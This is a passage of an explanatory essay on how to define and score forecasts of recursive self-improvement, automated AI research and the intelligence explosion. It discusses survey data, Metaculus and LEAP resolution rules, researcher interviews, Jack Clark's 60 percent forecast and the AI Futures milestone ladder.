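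Survey respondents can also disagree about whether something has already happened. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement, which it defined as AI helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human intervention. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26 percent said this already existed, 21 percent expected it within two years and 3 percent said it would never happen. The sample is small, but if a quarter of researchers think an event has happened and most of the others do not, a forecast of its date will be hard to score.

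### Rules and judges

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, writes the rules for resolving its questions in advance. One of its questions about AGI relies on a demanding Turing test. The AI must converse for at least two hours with judges who are experts in how AI systems fail. It passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants, or one person if there are five. Metaculus's administrators decide whether a published test meets the rules.

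The question resolves when someone publishes a successful test. If an AI could pass in 2027 but nobody organised the test until 2029, a forecaster who predicted 2027 would score badly despite being right about the technology.

Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take to arrive after early AGI. This gap is closer to the idea of an intelligence explosion than a single date, because a short gap means fast progress. But a judge needs to date both events, and an error in either date changes the gap. Suppose superintelligence arrives in January 2031. If AGI arrived in January 2029, the gap is 24 months, but a looser definition that puts AGI in January 2027 doubles it to 48. The gap can also be short merely because the definitions of AGI and superintelligence are similar.

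The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, uses its own experts as judges. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answers questions about AI at regular intervals. To count as AGI for the panel, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Letting the panel decide guarantees a ruling, but the forecasts are easy to misread. The institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled a "rapid" scenario for AI. The average answer was 23 percent. The institute first presented this as the probability of the rapid scenario and corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The average would be 23 percent if every expert were certain that the panel would split 23 to 77, but also if every expert saw a 23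 percent chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid" and a 77 percent chance that nobody would. In the first case they expect lasting disagreement about what happened, while in the second they are uncertain about what will happen.

An event that sounds clear can also be hard to judge. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 percent. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems. If the November proof counts, those forecasts score 0.04 and 0.49. But Alpöge developed the proof with Claude, so a judge has to decide how much of the work AI must do to be credited with solving a problem.

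### Interviews with 25 researchers

Interviews can reveal reasons that a survey misses. The split over red lines described earlier comes from interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The researchers invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Of those 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

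The interviewers supplied definitions, but the paper gives two versions of their definition of "intelligence explosion". In both, AI builds better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. In one version, this leads to "exponential growth", although exponential growth would not get faster each time. In the other, it leads to explosive growth "beyond our comprehension", which adds Vinge's limit on prediction to Good's loop. The participants used "singularity", "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way.

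Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about how hard that path would be and where it would lead:

- Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought that it would take conceptual breakthroughs.
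- Sixteen interviews included doubts about explosive growth for technical reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, but only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.
- Of the 20 who gave a clear view on release, half expected companies to keep AI that could do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release it. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for internal use, 17 out of 25.

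Some of the division between companies and universities may come from their cultures. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement, while one PhD student said that raising it at a university could make you look like "a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers have seen rapid progress firsthand, but their employers also benefit when investors expect more of it. People who believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join these companies.

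The sample was not random, and one author devised the categories for the answers alone, so the counts cannot show how common each view is among AI researchers. The milestones that participants suggested are more useful here:

- an AI that can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours;
- 10,000 lines of code without an error;
- an AI that trains a model with seven billion parameters almost entirely by itself;
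- a tenfold increase in what AI researchers can achieve.

One participant thought models might be five doublings away from completing 40-hour tasks and assumed that each doubling would take four months, which gives a date in spring 2027. By November 2026, METR's tests indicated that models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the milestone seems to have arrived a few months early. People went on arguing about whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

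A forecasting researcher among the participants said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. Outsiders could check the 10,000 lines of code, but an AI might manage them and still choose its experiments badly. A tenfold gain for researchers would be much stronger evidence of the loop, but only the companies have the records that would show it. If the companies keep their best systems internal, as half of those 20 participants expected, outside forecasters might not know when a question should resolve.

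### Jack Clark's 60 percent

In *Automating AI Research*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter, Clark gives a probability of at least 60 percent to "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. He means a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He does not expect it in 2026, but thinks an AI might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least with a model well below the frontier.

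Clark's case rests on AI's steady improvement at the separate parts of AI research. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of published papers using their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, where AI agents train small models further to improve their test results, the best agents scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for versions trained by human experts. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radically new ideas. But he shares Anthropic's view that most progress comes from routine engineering, so he thinks AI could still develop its own successors, though more slowly.

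At exactly 60 percent, Clark would score 0.16 if the event happened and 0.36 if it did not. Someone would first have to decide what "could plausibly" requires, and his forecast allows at least three rules for deciding that.

| Rule | What would have to happen by the end of 2028 | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Small demonstration | An AI trains a better version of a small model without help | Too easy: Clark expects this earlier than the same feat at the frontier |
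| Expert opinion | Most members of a panel agree that some system could build its successor | The experts may disagree about what is plausible |
| Full run | A leading AI builds a successor that beats it on tests chosen beforehand | A company may never try it, even if its AI could succeed |

The full run is the most convincing, but it needs a definition of "no human involved", because somebody will still approve the budget and replace broken chips. A workable rule could allow people to set the goal, pay for the computing and stop the run, but not to choose experiments, repair code or select training data. Auditors could then search the records for help that the rule forbids. OpenAI already counts how often people intervene in its agents' tasks, so companies can collect such records.

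A company might also, for safety, require a person to approve every important research decision. The full run would then never happen, and Clark would lose points under that rule even if he was right about the AI's ability, though an expert panel could still rule in his favour. Forecasters should therefore agree in advance whether they are predicting what AI can do or what companies will let it do.

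None of these rules covers speed. An AI could build its successor without help and still take longer than people would have. Like Vinge, Clark expects that automated AI research would lead to a future that is "nearly-impossible-to-forecast", but that prediction is not part of the event he put at 60 percent.

### The AI Futures ladder

Forecasters can include the speed of AI progress by predicting several milestones and the time between them. The *AI Futures Model* (2026), by Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Daniel Kokotajlo, does this. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*.

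| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the human coders at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI research, so that the company no longer needs human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpass the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and its median researcher |
| Top-expert-level AI | Match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task |
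| Superintelligence | Surpass the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually every cognitive task |

The model estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizon until AI can complete tasks long enough for it to take over all the coding. In the model, partly automated coding speeds up research, so the milestone arrives sooner.

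The superhuman researcher differs from the coder mainly in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from their results. The model assumes that AI's taste improves as training computation and software efficiency grow, until AI can replace the human researchers too. Fifteen of Field and colleagues' 25 participants made a similar distinction between having good ideas and carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be harder for AI. The rejected conference papers described earlier fit this view, since the agents managed the engineering but gave up on good hypotheses too soon.

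After that, better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, but good ideas become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh this, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, and superintelligence follows soon. Otherwise, progress slows unless the company gets more computing power.

The ladder makes it easier to see where forecasters disagree. Someone who expects the automated coder in 2028 and superintelligence in 2060 probably doubts that AI will acquire good research taste, or expects ideas to run out. But the higher milestones depend on a scale for skill. A researcher who produces twice as many useful results as the median might be one unit ahead on one scale and several units ahead on another, so "twice the gap" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a scale.

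### Agreement on everything except the singularity

Ajeya Cotra argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" hide disagreement because people interpret them so differently. She proposes a more vivid milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. If every human died, these AI systems could keep themselves running and make more copies indefinitely. To do this, they would have to mine materials, manufacture chips and maintain power stations. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd.

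Cotra's milestone does reveal the disagreement, but nobody can run the test. She expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and it's unclear whether the few remaining human workers are essential. A self-sufficient AI population would meet her definition even if it copied itself without ever becoming more capable. She expects such a population to undergo an intelligence explosion, but deliberately leaves that out of the definition.

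With any of these substitutes, forecasters can agree about every measurable event and still disagree about the singularity. Suppose Ana and Ben both give these probabilities for the end of 2035:

| Event | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 90% | 90% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 70% | 70% |
| Superintelligence | 40% | 40% |
| "The singularity" | 70% | 20% |

Ana thinks the singularity begins when AI does all AI research. Ben reserves the word for a superintelligence that makes the future impossible to predict, and he thinks only half of possible superintelligences would do that. If superhuman AI researchers exist by 2035 but superintelligence does not, Ana and Ben will get the same scores on the first three events, but they will disagree about whether the singularity has happened.
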